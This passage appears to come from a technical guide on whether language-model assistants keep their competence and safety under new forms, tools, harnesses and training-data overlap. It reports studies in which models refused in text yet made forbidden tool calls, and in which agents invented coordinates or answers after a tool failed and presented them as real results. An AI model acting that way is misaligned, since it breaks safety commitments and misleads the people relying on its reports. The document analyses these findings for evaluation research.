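This comparison can't isolate the effect of form, because the tools and the wording changed too. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison that kept the prompts and rules identical. Access to tools still led to violations by models that had complied in text, so the effect can occur without a change in wording. The two forms can also conflict within one response. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found cases where a model refused in its text but still made the forbidden tool call.

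Gupta and colleagues found that models' refusals in chat often failed to carry over to tool use. Because they tested finished models and didn't train any themselves, they couldn't establish whether safety training on chat prompts alone was the cause. That would require comparing two copies of a model, one with safety training only in chat and one with safety training in tool use as well.

In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available, which partly explains the forbidden calls. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented some of those calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

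### Graders on unfamiliar forms

All these scores depend on a judgment of the right answer, which can be harder to make in a new form of discourse. In GENTLE, two annotators marked mentions of people, events and other things. Their agreement, measured by F1, was 96.7 on mathematical proofs but only 70.2 on esports commentary. The esports figure rose to 92.5 when the labels for type didn't have to match. The annotators therefore mostly agreed on where the mentions were and disagreed about how to classify them, a problem that clearer instructions might fix.

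Other disagreements arise because annotators lack expertise. Two annotators analyzed the legal citation "410 U.S. 113" differently because one treated the case as the main element and the other chose the volume that contains it. The makers should have people who know court transcripts label the cross-examinations. For a sample from every form, they should have two annotators who know that form label each item.

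Labeling errors can look like a loss of transfer. Let a be the share of pairs that the assistant judges correctly and e the share of wrong labels. If the assistant and the annotators make their errors independently, the measured score is

a · (1 − e) + (1 − a) · e.

Suppose the assistant is right about 86% of the pairs in both forms, but 3% of the news labels and 10% of the interview labels are wrong. It would score 84% on news and 79% on interviews, an apparent loss of 5 points with no change in competence. The same wrong labels would also lower a target-trained model's score, so most of this false loss would disappear from the target drop.

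The makers can detect the problem from how often two annotators agree. If each makes independent errors at rate e, they agree on (1 − e)² + e² of the pairs, which is 94% for the news articles and 82% for the interviews. But errors aren't always independent. If the annotators and the assistant all overlook the same hedges, the annotators will agree often and the assistant's score will be too high.

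Model graders need a similar check in each form. Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to decide whether a chat response was a refusal, and a second model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it on 97.4% of 538 examples. Both models come from the same developer and could make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish that they were right. The rules for tool calls flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with harmless requests, which is a rough estimate of their false alarm rate but doesn't show how many harmful calls they miss. Since the two forms had different graders, some of the measured gap could come from the grading.

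Human review of the new form itself is more informative. Laban and Hayashi inspected several hundred of their simulated conversations by hand. They found errors by the simulated user or the automatic graders in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%, which is too few to explain a 39% loss.

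## Testing with changed tools

The makers' fourth claim is that the assistant judges support equally well after its search tool changes. Suppose each test item gives a claim and a citation, and the assistant has to fetch the cited article with its search tool before judging whether the article supports the claim. It then has to both operate the tool and weigh the evidence. A changed tool can interfere with either skill, and the score alone doesn't show which was affected.

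### Nine changes and what must stay fixed

The table orders changes to tools from the most superficial, a new name, to a new harness. A harness is the software that sets a model's prompts, action format, feedback, memory and limits. A tester who makes several changes at once can't tell which one caused a drop in performance.

| Change | What it tests | What must stay fixed | How to check that the task is solvable |
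|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed tool | reading descriptions instead of remembering names | description, parameters, output | repeat the old correct calls under the new name |
| Altered schema | passing the same information under other keys | name, function, output | translate the old calls into the new schema |
| New output format | finding the content in an unfamiliar layout | every fact, and the order of results | have a person answer from the new output |
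| Error or empty return | noticing a failure and trying another route | the other tools and the right answer | reach the answer by the other route |
| Changed function | following the current description | name and parameters | recompute every right answer |
| Reversed dependencies | planning calls in a new order | the questions and the data | find a new route and count its calls |
| Unseen tool | learning a tool from its description | the questions and the data | solve the item with the new tool |
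| Removed tool | recognizing what is no longer possible | all the other tools | confirm that no other route exists, or find one |
| New harness | operating another interface | model, tasks, tools, budgets, scorer | run a known solution through the new harness |

The most reliable way to check that a task can still be solved with the changed tools is to write a short program that makes the right calls and submits the answer to the usual scorer. If the program fails, so will any model. The program should use only information that the assistant can also obtain. For example, if the search tool starts returning the oldest article first, its description has to include this, because otherwise no system could know it before its first call.

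An empty list of results can be correct. If the archive lacks an article, the assistant should report that it found nothing. A test of whether the assistant recovers from a wrongly empty list therefore needs evidence that the article exists, such as a full citation, and a second search tool that can find it. The makers should also run the assistant with both tools working, because the extra tool alone might confuse it.

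An assistant that loses its only search tool can no longer check the claim, and the right response is to say so. If the test allows only "supported" and "not supported", an assistant that never saw the article could say "not supported" and be right half the time. The test's makers need to allow a third answer, such as "cannot check", and confirm from the log that the assistant fetched the article whenever it gave one of the other two.

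### How one early error spreads

A system that labels single images makes one decision per image, so an altered image affects one answer. An agent makes a series of decisions, each based on what happened before. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this with a history h(t), which contains the user's request and every action and observation so far. The model chooses its next action a(t) from the history, the tool returns an observation o(t), and the history becomes

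h(t+1) = (h(t), a(t), o(t)).

A misleading observation stays in the history and can affect every later action.

In one example, Lv and colleagues renamed the tool `search_map_coordinates` to `search_for_map_coordinates`. A fine-tuned model had to find the distance between a point and a named place. It called the tool by its old name, received an error, then made up coordinates for the place and passed them to the distance tool. The output would look like a normal result because that tool can't check whether coordinates are made up.

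A small drop in accuracy per call can greatly reduce the chance of completing a task. Suppose a task needs five calls, each call is right with probability p, and one wrong call ruins the task. If errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability p⁵. When a changed tool lowers p from 98% to 93%, success falls from 90% to 70%. If the agent can recover from half of its errors at that lower accuracy, its effective p is 96.5% and it succeeds 84% of the time. Tests with changed tools therefore measure recovery as well as accuracy on single calls.

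The makers should report scores by the number of tool calls a task requires, and record the first error in each failed run, because later errors may only be its consequences. They can also restart failed runs at the first error, insert the correct call and its output, and let the assistant continue. If it then succeeds about as often as usual, the first errors probably caused most of the loss.

### From renamed tools to reversed dependencies

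Lv and colleagues tested most of these changes in a setting they call OpenAgent, which has 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool gives the coordinates for a name, another the phone number for a set of coordinates, and another the name for a phone number. The rest give distances, ticket prices, districts and categories. Random strings replace the real names and phone numbers, so a model can't answer from memory. The training and test questions are about different places and take one to six steps.

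Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, in two ways on 6,050 items and tested it on 880. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the tasks itself and receives a reward that depends mostly on the final answer. The table gives accuracy at the end of training. Where they changed one tool at a time, it gives the average over those tools.

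| Change | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Random identifier as the tool's name | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Different key for the parameters | 31.8% | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| Different output format | 29.3% | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| Error, with a spare tool available | 22.2% | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| Empty return, with a spare tool available | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
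| Error that names the spare tool | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Different factor in a price calculation | 29.2% | 72.7% | 92.4% |
| Reversed dependencies | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

Changing the keys and output formats made almost no difference, but the changes were small. For example, the key `args` became `arguments`, and a "location" field in the output became the text "location is".

Tool names mattered more, especially after supervised fine-tuning. Changing `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 82.3% to 66.9%, while the model trained by reinforcement learning still scored 90.9%. Both models had the description of what the tool does.

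The wording of the error message helps show why a model failed. The reinforcement-learning model scored 67.7% after a plain error and 89.1% when the message named the spare tool. It could evidently use that tool, so most of its loss after a plain error came from not trying it. The fine-tuned model gained only 2 points from the same hint. When the spare tool was present but nothing failed, the two models scored 89.2% and 81.8% respectively, so the tool's presence alone doesn't explain these losses.

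In the price test, a tool that had returned half of the original adult price now returned a tenth of it, and its description gave the new fraction. The model had to calculate the original price from the tool's output. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 68.9%, while the other model's did not fall. In a related case, the fine-tuned model correctly read the new factor as 0.1 but then wrote that 18.8 ÷ 0.1 is 94, which is the result for 0.2, a factor from its training.

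An average over all 880 items understates such a loss, because most items don't use the changed tool. Only about 34% of the dataset concerns prices. If the test set has the same mix and the fall of 13.4 points came entirely from those items, accuracy on them fell by at least 39 points. The makers should report a separate score for the items that require the changed tool.

Reversed dependencies caused the largest loss for both training methods. A lookup that gave a name from a phone number in training gave a phone number from a name in the test, so familiar sequences of calls no longer worked. The three basic lookups form a ring, from name to coordinates to phone number and back to name. If all three are reversed, a model can still reach every piece of information, but some questions need more calls than before and others fewer.

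Lv and colleagues found that both models often followed the old order even though the descriptions stated the new one. Between 40 and 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's score rose from 54.0% to 91.4% with the original tools, but only from 37.4% to 43.6% with the reversed ones. The fine-tuned model's score with reversed tools was less stable, rising from 15.1% after 600 steps to 39.7% after 800, while its score with the original tools barely changed.

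A model trained with the reversed tools would show how much of the loss comes from harder items, but Lv and colleagues didn't report one. To check whether the artificial environment was responsible for several other results, they replaced the distance tool with a live map service and retrained both models. They found the same general patterns for changed names, errors and missing tools, but didn't repeat the test of reversed dependencies.

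### Why a drop needs the absolute score beside it

Lv and colleagues report most losses as an "accuracy delta". This is a percentage of each model's own score with the original tools, not a number of percentage points. The choice of measure changes the ranking of the models on reversed dependencies:

| Model | Original tools | Reversed tools | Loss in points | Loss as a share of own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
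| Base model | 29.3% | 20.2% | 9.1 | 31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.3% | 39.7% | 42.6 | 52% |
| Reinforcement learning | 91.4% | 43.6% | 47.7 | 52% |

The base model looks the most robust by either measure of loss, but it had little accuracy to lose and gives the fewest right answers. The reinforcement-learning model lost the most points but still had the highest score. Choosing a model for the reversed tools requires the absolute scores. The share of the training gain that each model retained shows how much of the training carried over. It was 37% for supervised fine-tuning and 38% for reinforcement learning, so the two methods did about equally well by that measure.

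Absolute scores also make reporting errors easier to find. Lv and colleagues propose adding altered solutions to the fine-tuning data, for example with unexpected errors or reworded tool names. In their summary, they say this greatly reduced the loss from reversed dependencies. But the losses they list there for the original models, 8.5% for the base model and 28.0% for the fine-tuned one, match their detailed results for a move to medical questions, not those for reversed dependencies. The reported improvement is therefore probably for medical questions.

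### Unseen and removed tools

When an unseen tool is added, a model can ignore it and still keep its score. Lv and colleagues added tools that did the work of two old ones in a single call. The fine-tuned model rarely called the new tools, yet its accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%. The reinforcement-learning model called them seven to 14 times as often. To find out whether a model can use an unseen tool, an evaluator has to disable the old tools that do the same work or score the calls as well as the answers.

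The medical test replaced each of the 12 tools with a medical equivalent, such as a lookup for clinics, and kept the connections between tools the same. The fine-tuned model scored 59.2% and the reinforcement-learning model 87.8%. These scores are evidence of transfer to new names and a new topic, but not to tools with unfamiliar functions.

Lv and colleagues tested removed tools by making a necessary tool fail permanently and providing no alternative. The base model correctly declined to answer 12.2% of these items, while the fine-tuned model declined only 0.2%. The fine-tuned model tended to state a made-up result as if the tool had worked. The reinforcement-learning model usually acknowledged the failure but often made up an answer anyway, in one case by assuming a distance of 10,000 meters. Its rewards had all come from tasks that had an answer, so it may have learned always to give one.

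Adding altered solutions to the fine-tuning data raised the rate of correct refusals to 99.6%. Those solutions included fatal errors with no alternative, followed by a refusal, which is almost exactly the test condition. The figure therefore shows what training on the new condition can achieve, much as a target-trained model's score would. It is weak evidence that a model would refuse after a different kind of failure. A high refusal rate is useful only if the model still answers items it can solve, so researchers should report unnecessary refusals too.

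### A score belongs to a model with its harness

Changing the harness can change a model's score even when the model and the tasks stay the same. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark with the standard harness and 90% with one that the model's developer designed. The 30-point difference isn't progress, because the model is the same in both tests.

The standard harness is the better choice for comparing models from different developers. To predict how a product will perform, the evaluator should use the harness the product will use, provided that nobody tuned it on the test tasks. A report that gives only the model's name and a percentage omits the harness, which also affects the score.

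In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model for office tasks such as handling e-mail and calendars, and tested it on the benchmark Claw-Eval with different harnesses. With a simple harness that alternates reasoning and action, the model solved 59.6% of tasks in at least one of three attempts and 31.7% in all three. With another harness, ZeroClaw, the same model solved 73.9% in at least one attempt and 41.0% in all three.

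The higher score doesn't show that the model's training carried over fully to ZeroClaw. A better harness can help a model more than its unfamiliarity hurts, and training with ZeroClaw might have raised the score further. Peng and colleagues compared two complete harnesses, so their result doesn't show which part of ZeroClaw helped either.

### Separating task competence from interface competence

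A model that fails with a new harness may lack the skill to solve the task, or it may have that skill but be unable to apply it through that harness. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) calls these two abilities task competence and interface competence, and separates them by training each without the other.

Their clearest experiment used tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which a model calls functions over several turns, for example to operate a file system. They used 600 tasks for training and 200 for testing. Four harnesses used the same task texts, functions, budgets and scorer, but each required calls in a different format: native tool calls (the model's built-in format), JSON, Python-style lines, or XML tags.

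An untrained copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was first tested in every harness. Its scores ranged from 20.6% with XML to 44.6% with native calls. Across the three harnesses later used for training, it solved 141 tasks at least once, including 16 that it solved only with JSON or Python-style calls. Luck may explain some of those 16, because four attempts in each of three harnesses gave the model 12 chances per task instead of four.

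Next, they collected successful solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and trained copies of the small model on them. The table gives scores averaged over four training runs.

| Harness used in training | Native calls | JSON | Python-style | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.6% | 33.5% | 28.2% | 20.6% |
| Native calls | 53.8% | 0.1% | 14.2% | 1.3% |
| JSON | 23.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% | 15.8% |
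| Python-style | 31.5% | 33.8% | 47.7% | 17.8% |
| All three | 60.2% | 50.2% | 49.1% | 20.5% |

Training with native calls improved the model's results with native calls but nearly eliminated its successes with JSON. A general loss of task knowledge can't explain this, because the same model did better on the same tasks with native calls. Training through three harnesses prevented such collapses but didn't improve results with XML, which the training didn't include.

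### Rehearsing the interface

Lee and colleagues train interface competence alone through what they call harness rehearsal, which replaces the task with exact instructions. In one rehearsal, the instructions are to list the files in a folder, take the first entry that doesn't start with a dot, and create a file whose name contains that entry. The model has to read the output of the first call and use it in the second, but it doesn't have to work out which calls to make.

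They then chose native calls as the target harness. One copy of the model received task training through the other two training harnesses, JSON and Python-style. A second received only rehearsal with native calls, and a third received both. The table gives their scores with native calls from one training run, and the average of four runs in brackets.

| | No rehearsal | Rehearsal with native calls |
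|---|---|---|
| No task training | 44.6% | 32.5% (31.1%) |
| Task training through the other harnesses | 8.5% (12.8%) | 58.8% (56.8%) |

Each kind of training alone lowered the score, but the two together raised it above the base model's. If their effects had been additive, the combined score would have been below zero. Task training through the other harnesses must have taught the model something useful that it couldn't apply with native calls until it had practiced them.

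The target-trained copy, which received its task training with native calls, averaged 53.8%, so the target drop was 41.0 points without rehearsal and −3.0 points with it. An evaluator who saw only the 12.8% score without rehearsal might have concluded that task competence doesn't transfer between harnesses.

The models' outputs support this explanation. In the lowest-scoring runs after task training alone, about 40% of the model's turns contained a call written as text in the JSON or Python-style format instead of a native call. After rehearsal, about 1% of turns did.

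### Checking other explanations

The combined training used 1,070 solutions and the task training alone used 802, so the extra material might have caused the improvement. Lee and colleagues cut the combined set to 802, and the model still scored 56% to 57%. When they instead repeated task solutions to reach 1,070, it scored only 7.8%. When they added rehearsal with JSON instead of native calls, it scored 13.5%, while task training alone scored 23.6% in that comparison. The benefit therefore depended on practicing the target interface.

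Rehearsal might also have taught the model something about the tasks. But on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated reasoning problems, the model only had to copy a given answer into a file during rehearsal, so this can't have taught it how to solve new problems. The model scored about 20% with either task training or rehearsal alone, close to the base model's 18%, and 37% with both.

The model that produced the rehearsal examples had been trained on task solutions in the target harness, so its examples might have carried over some of that knowledge. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with examples from Qwen3-32B, which had no such training. On the function-calling tasks, the combined score was 54.2%, only 3.3 points lower than with the original examples.

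They also used automatic rules to sort the failures into task failures and interface failures, such as a call that the harness can't read or an answer that never reaches the scorer. With task training alone, 65.8% of all function-calling runs were interface failures and 10.4% were task failures. With rehearsal added, the figures were 7.0% and 35.1%. Many runs that had previously stopped at the interface now continued far enough to fail at the task. The number of task failures in the original test was therefore a poor guide to how much task competence the model lacked.

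Sorting failures by these automatic rules is less reliable in other cases. On MedAgentBench, where agents work with patient records, the rules counted interface failures in 25.4% of runs after rehearsal, while the estimate from human annotators' labels on a sample was 59.7%. In some of those runs, the agent wrote down an answer and then repeated invalid calls until time ran out, so the rules and the annotators classified the failure differently. The annotators also saw the automatic label before choosing their own, which may have influenced them.

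### What reinforcement learning preserves

Lee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning through one harness didn't reduce performance with others, whereas supervised training did. On MedAgentBench, reinforcement learning through the benchmark's own harness raised the base model's score with that harness from 36.1% to 59.8%. The score with native calls went from 24.3% to 25.1%. Supervised training through the same harness lowered the native-call score to 18.6%.

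The result agrees with the smaller losses after reinforcement learning in most of the OpenAgent tests. But an unchanged score doesn't show that the training transferred. The model gained 23.7 points with the harness used in training and 0.8 with native calls, so it retained about 3% of its gain with native calls. With XML, it retained about 30%. These shares are very uncertain because there were only 61 test tasks, but they show why the makers should report both the loss relative to the base model and the gain retained.

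### Limits and a simpler test for the assistant

Lee and colleagues trained only models with 4 billion parameters and held out only one harness from training for each benchmark. Results with that harness varied. On the easier Reasoning Gym problems, training through the other three harnesses lowered Qwen3-4B's average score with the fourth from 20.8% to 13.1%, and Gemma-3-4B's score fell from 16.4% to zero. Larger models, or models trained with many harnesses, might lose much less. Lee and colleagues also chose tasks that don't depend on special tools or external memory, so their results may not apply to harnesses that differ in what they allow a model to do.

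Not every new harness needs both kinds of training. On MedAgentBench, with native calls as the target, rehearsal alone scored 39.6% and both kinds together scored 36.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. Rehearsal can also help with a harness that the task training didn't include. On the function-calling tasks, one model was trained through three harnesses, none of which used XML. Adding 186 rehearsal examples with XML raised its XML score from 19.9% to 36.6% and changed its scores with the other harnesses by at most 1.2 points.

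The makers can use rehearsal instructions as a test even if they don't want to retrain the assistant. They could tell it to search for an article by its exact title and submit the article's third sentence. This requires the same interface skills as the real task but no judgment about evidence.

Suppose the assistant completes 99% of these exercises with its usual harness and 80% with a new one, while its score on the real task falls from 84% to 66%. If runs that fail at the interface count as wrong and the two skills are independent, its accuracy once it has the article is 84 ÷ 99, or about 85%. With the new harness, its expected score is 80% of that, or 68%, so interface failures would explain about 16 of the 18 points lost. The 16-point estimate is too low if the real task needs longer sequences of calls than the exercises, so the makers should give the exercises sequences of the same length.

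## Searching the training data for overlap with the test

A test under new conditions still has to be independent of the training data. An evaluator who has that data can search it for test items and their equivalents. Without it, the evaluator has only the model's behavior as evidence. Suppose the makers want to check the 800 items from the eight held-out publishers, and the base model's developer lets them search everything the model trained on.

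### Listing every training stage

The makers first list every dataset that has changed the model's parameters. The list includes the pretraining text, the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, the pairs of better and worse answers for preference training, the tasks for reinforcement learning, and their own 12,000 pairs. It should also include any text that another model generated, along with the material it was generated from.

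Copies of test items can enter the data late in training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo developers had filtered their data against benchmarks, and the ZebraLogic score they reported rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. They have since corrected the error.

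An overlap check can also miss a source because the project was wrong about how that source was used. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic items shared a run of 13 words with the training data, because both came from the same pool of problems. The script that built the training data checked the other sources for overlap but skipped this pool, because the project assumed it was used only for evaluation.

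### From exact copies to equivalent items

One of the 800 test items contains the claim that a city cut its library budget by a tenth. Its article includes the sentence "The council on Tuesday approved a library budget of 4.5 million, down from 5.0 million last year." The makers can search the training data for this item in several ways.

An exact search looks for the whole text, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. An n-gram search looks for any run of n consecutive words that appears in both the test and the training data. The program builds an index of the test's n-grams, then reads the training data once and records the file and line of each match. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes such a search with runs of eight words, and many developers use 13.

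A search for near-duplicates compares texts as a whole. If A and B are the sets of words in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|.

Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two texts as the fraction of their distinct items, often short runs of words, that appear in both. A typical threshold for flagging a pair as near-duplicates is 0.8. Programs estimate the similarity from compact fingerprints of each text, a technique called MinHash.

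Retrieval by embedding can find similar texts even when they share few words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings u and v are is cosine similarity, u·v ÷ (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The table applies these methods to five sentences from training articles. The cosine similarities are invented.

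| Sentence in the training data | 13 words in a row | 8 words in a row | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council on Tuesday approved a library budget of 4.5 million, down from 5.0 million last year." | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "On Tuesday the council approved a library budget of 4.5 million, down from 5.0 million a year earlier." | no | yes | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| "Spending on the city's libraries will fall from 5.0 million to 4.5 million, the council decided." | no | no | 0.30 | 0.86 |
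| "The council on Tuesday approved a new library, the first in 20 years." | no | no | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| "The hospital has 360 beds, down from 400 last year." | no | no | 0.24 | 0.58 |

Every method that compares words misses the paraphrase about library spending, whose Jaccard similarity to the test sentence is even lower than that of the unrelated report on a new library. The paraphrase's embedding is close to that of the test sentence, but so is the unrelated report's, so someone has to judge the pairs that the search retrieves. In the Olmo 3 data, Spiesberger and colleagues found that only 60% to 85% of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates.

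The judge, a person or a language model, needs the full items, including their claims and labels. Pretraining data that contains only the library article exposes the model to the evidence but not the label, whereas fine-tuning data that pairs the article with the same claim marked "supported" also exposes it to the answer. The makers should record these two kinds of match separately.

The hospital sentence might be paired with the claim that the hospital cut its beds by a tenth. The pair concerns a different event but requires the same calculation, so whether it counts as a duplicate depends on the judge's instructions.

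Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, combined several of these methods to check a small language model's training data. They searched the pretraining data for runs of five words shared with the test, giving rare runs more weight. Each candidate's score was 0.75 times the overlap between the questions plus 0.25 times the overlap between the answers. They counted a candidate as contaminated if its score reached 0.8 or the answer overlap alone reached 0.5, and people checked the borderline cases. For the fine-tuning data, they retrieved pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, which a language model and then people judged. They report no embedding search of the pretraining data, so they could have missed paraphrases there.

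### Rescoring the test without the flagged items

Once the makers know which items overlap, they can remove them and compute the score again. The assistant answered 568 of the 800 items correctly, or 71%. Suppose the search flags 40 items and the assistant answered 36 of those correctly, or 90%. On the remaining 760 it has 532 right answers, or 70%. The change follows from a simple formula, in which f is the share of items flagged:

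full score − cleaned score = f · (score on flagged items − score on the others).

Here this is 0.05 × 20, or 1 point. Removing so few flagged items can hardly change the score. Even if all 40 flagged answers had been right, the cleaned score would be 69.5%.

The 20-point gap between flagged and unflagged items doesn't prove that exposure helped, because claims repeated on many websites may be easier anyway. Overlap also doesn't guarantee an effect. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites Magar and Schwartz's finding that a model can memorize a test item without using that memory when it answers.

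Rescoring can change results substantially when the overlap is large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, removing the 175 logic items changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, enough to alter a ranking. Yang and colleagues rescored eight benchmarks and found changes ranging from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 2.3. A score may rise because the removed items were harder, so a rise doesn't mean that exposure hurt the model.

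The result can also depend on the length of the runs. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of each item's tokens that lay in runs also found in the training data. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the model scored 81.1 on items with a share below 20% and 85.5 on items with a share of at least 80%, compared with 82.3 overall. The difference was significant by the paper's test with runs of 13 tokens, but not with runs of 20. Evaluators should choose the run length before they see the scores, and report it.

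### Retraining without the matching data

A more direct check is to delete the matching training data, retrain the model and score it on the same items, so that the test's difficulty stays the same. Retraining also removes any benefit that training on copies of some items brings to the others, which rescoring leaves in place.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did both. They had found that models do better on a group of seven benchmarks after training on web documents with word frequencies similar to those of the benchmarks. A model with 1.34 billion parameters scored 62.39% after training on documents chosen this way and 58.26% after training on randomly chosen ones. But the selection might have favored documents that contained the benchmark questions.

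Kim and colleagues removed every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training corpus. This took out 161 of 36,934 items, and the gain became 4.16 points. They also deleted every matching document from the training corpus, 0.13% of its 630 million documents, then repeated the selection and trained models from scratch. Models trained on the selected documents scored 62.17% and those trained on random documents scored 58.77%, a gain of 3.40 points.

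Most of the gain remained, and each model's score changed by no more than it might between two training runs. Kim and colleagues conclude that their audit rules out contamination as the explanation, but it rules out only copies that share 13 words in a row. A method that selects documents for their benchmark-like vocabulary might also favor paraphrases of benchmark questions, which neither half of the audit would detect.

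Few evaluators can afford to pretrain a model again. The makers can at least delete the pairs that match the test from their own 12,000 and repeat the fine-tuning, but any overlap in the base model's data would remain.

### Equivalent problems in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues wanted to know how common equivalent items are and how much they raise scores. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They call training on such duplicates soft contamination.

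Researchers searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, they took the 0.1% of training items with the closest embeddings. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged whether up to 100 of these from each of five datasets were semantic duplicates of the problem. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the programming contest problems in CodeForces. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only that match would have missed most of the problems with duplicates.

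In 63% of the duplicate CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems differ in more than wording, but the same algorithm solves both. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The first problem becomes the second if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but the solver has to notice this.

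The team then applied the filters that developers describe in their model releases, along with some standard alternatives, to the pairs it had found. The most effective method, a search for matching strings of 50 characters that OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. The Olmo developers had already filtered the data, which probably removed some of the easily detected duplicates, so the same methods might remove a larger share from unfiltered data.

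### How reliable the judge was

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against 190 pairs they labeled by hand. It accepted as duplicates at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same problem. When the test problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

They conclude that their estimates are lower bounds, since the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly reported and the search covered only part of the data. This is plausible for the number of duplicate pairs, but less certain for the share of problems with at least one duplicate, because a single false alarm is enough to flag a problem. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, independently of one another, a problem with no duplicates would have a 63% chance of being flagged after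 100 candidates. A second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many such errors. False alarms can explain little of the MBPP result, because about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates.

### How much equivalent items raise scores

To measure the effect on scores, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. For one benchmark, MuSR, they used 250 murder mysteries, each told in a long story. They had found no duplicates of these in Olmo 3's data, so they generated new stories with the same underlying logic. A stronger model wrote the solutions for training.

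Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on the mysteries with duplicates in the training data and on the held-out ones. Exact copies and semantic duplicates had about the same effect. Training on items that had similar embeddings but weren't duplicates left accuracy between 65% and 69%. Part of the gain depended on the quality of the solutions, since those from a weaker teacher raised accuracy to only about 82%.

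The other benchmarks gave different results. On MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the duplicated problems and by 7.2 on the others. On ZebraLogic it barely helped, and training on the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. Olmo 3 had already trained on duplicates from both benchmarks, which complicates those comparisons.

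These experiments used far more duplicates than training data would normally contain, so the team also estimated a natural rate. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates of a given MBPP problem, which works out to about 4 duplicates per 10,000 items. The team fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated this with 500 of the examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. The table gives accuracy on the 125 held-out mysteries after ten passes through the data.

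| Base model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised the held-out scores by 10 to 11 points. Olmo, however, had no gain after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

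The "natural" rate also comes from short programming exercises, which are much more common on the web than logic-based murder mysteries. And because the team duplicated 125 mysteries at once, 5% of the training examples came from a single kind of problem. The 10 to 11 points indicate how much duplication at such a rate can raise a score, but not how much any published MuSR score is inflated.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe the effect as shallow generalization, meaning that the gains reach other items in the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains don't reach related benchmarks is weak. The related benchmark for MuSR was TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, compared with about 24% for guessing. Scores on a test that hard could stay flat even if the model had become better at solving mysteries. For ZebraLogic, the comparison was a set of science questions,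 which require different skills. For MBPP, it was HumanEval, another programming benchmark, and the gain did transfer, with semantic duplicates raising the score from 55.3% to 67.0%.

### What a search can miss

The makers' cleaned score of 70% is reassuring only if their search found most of the affected items. Suppose they searched only for n-grams and flagged 40 items, but 400 of the 800 items actually have an equivalent in the training data. If the assistant judged 90% of those 400 correctly and scored 71% overall, it got 208 of the other 400 right, or 52%. Removing the 40 flagged items lowers the overall score only to 70%, because the 360 missed items remain and make up almost half of the cleaned set. The cleaned score is therefore 18 points higher than the score on unaffected items.

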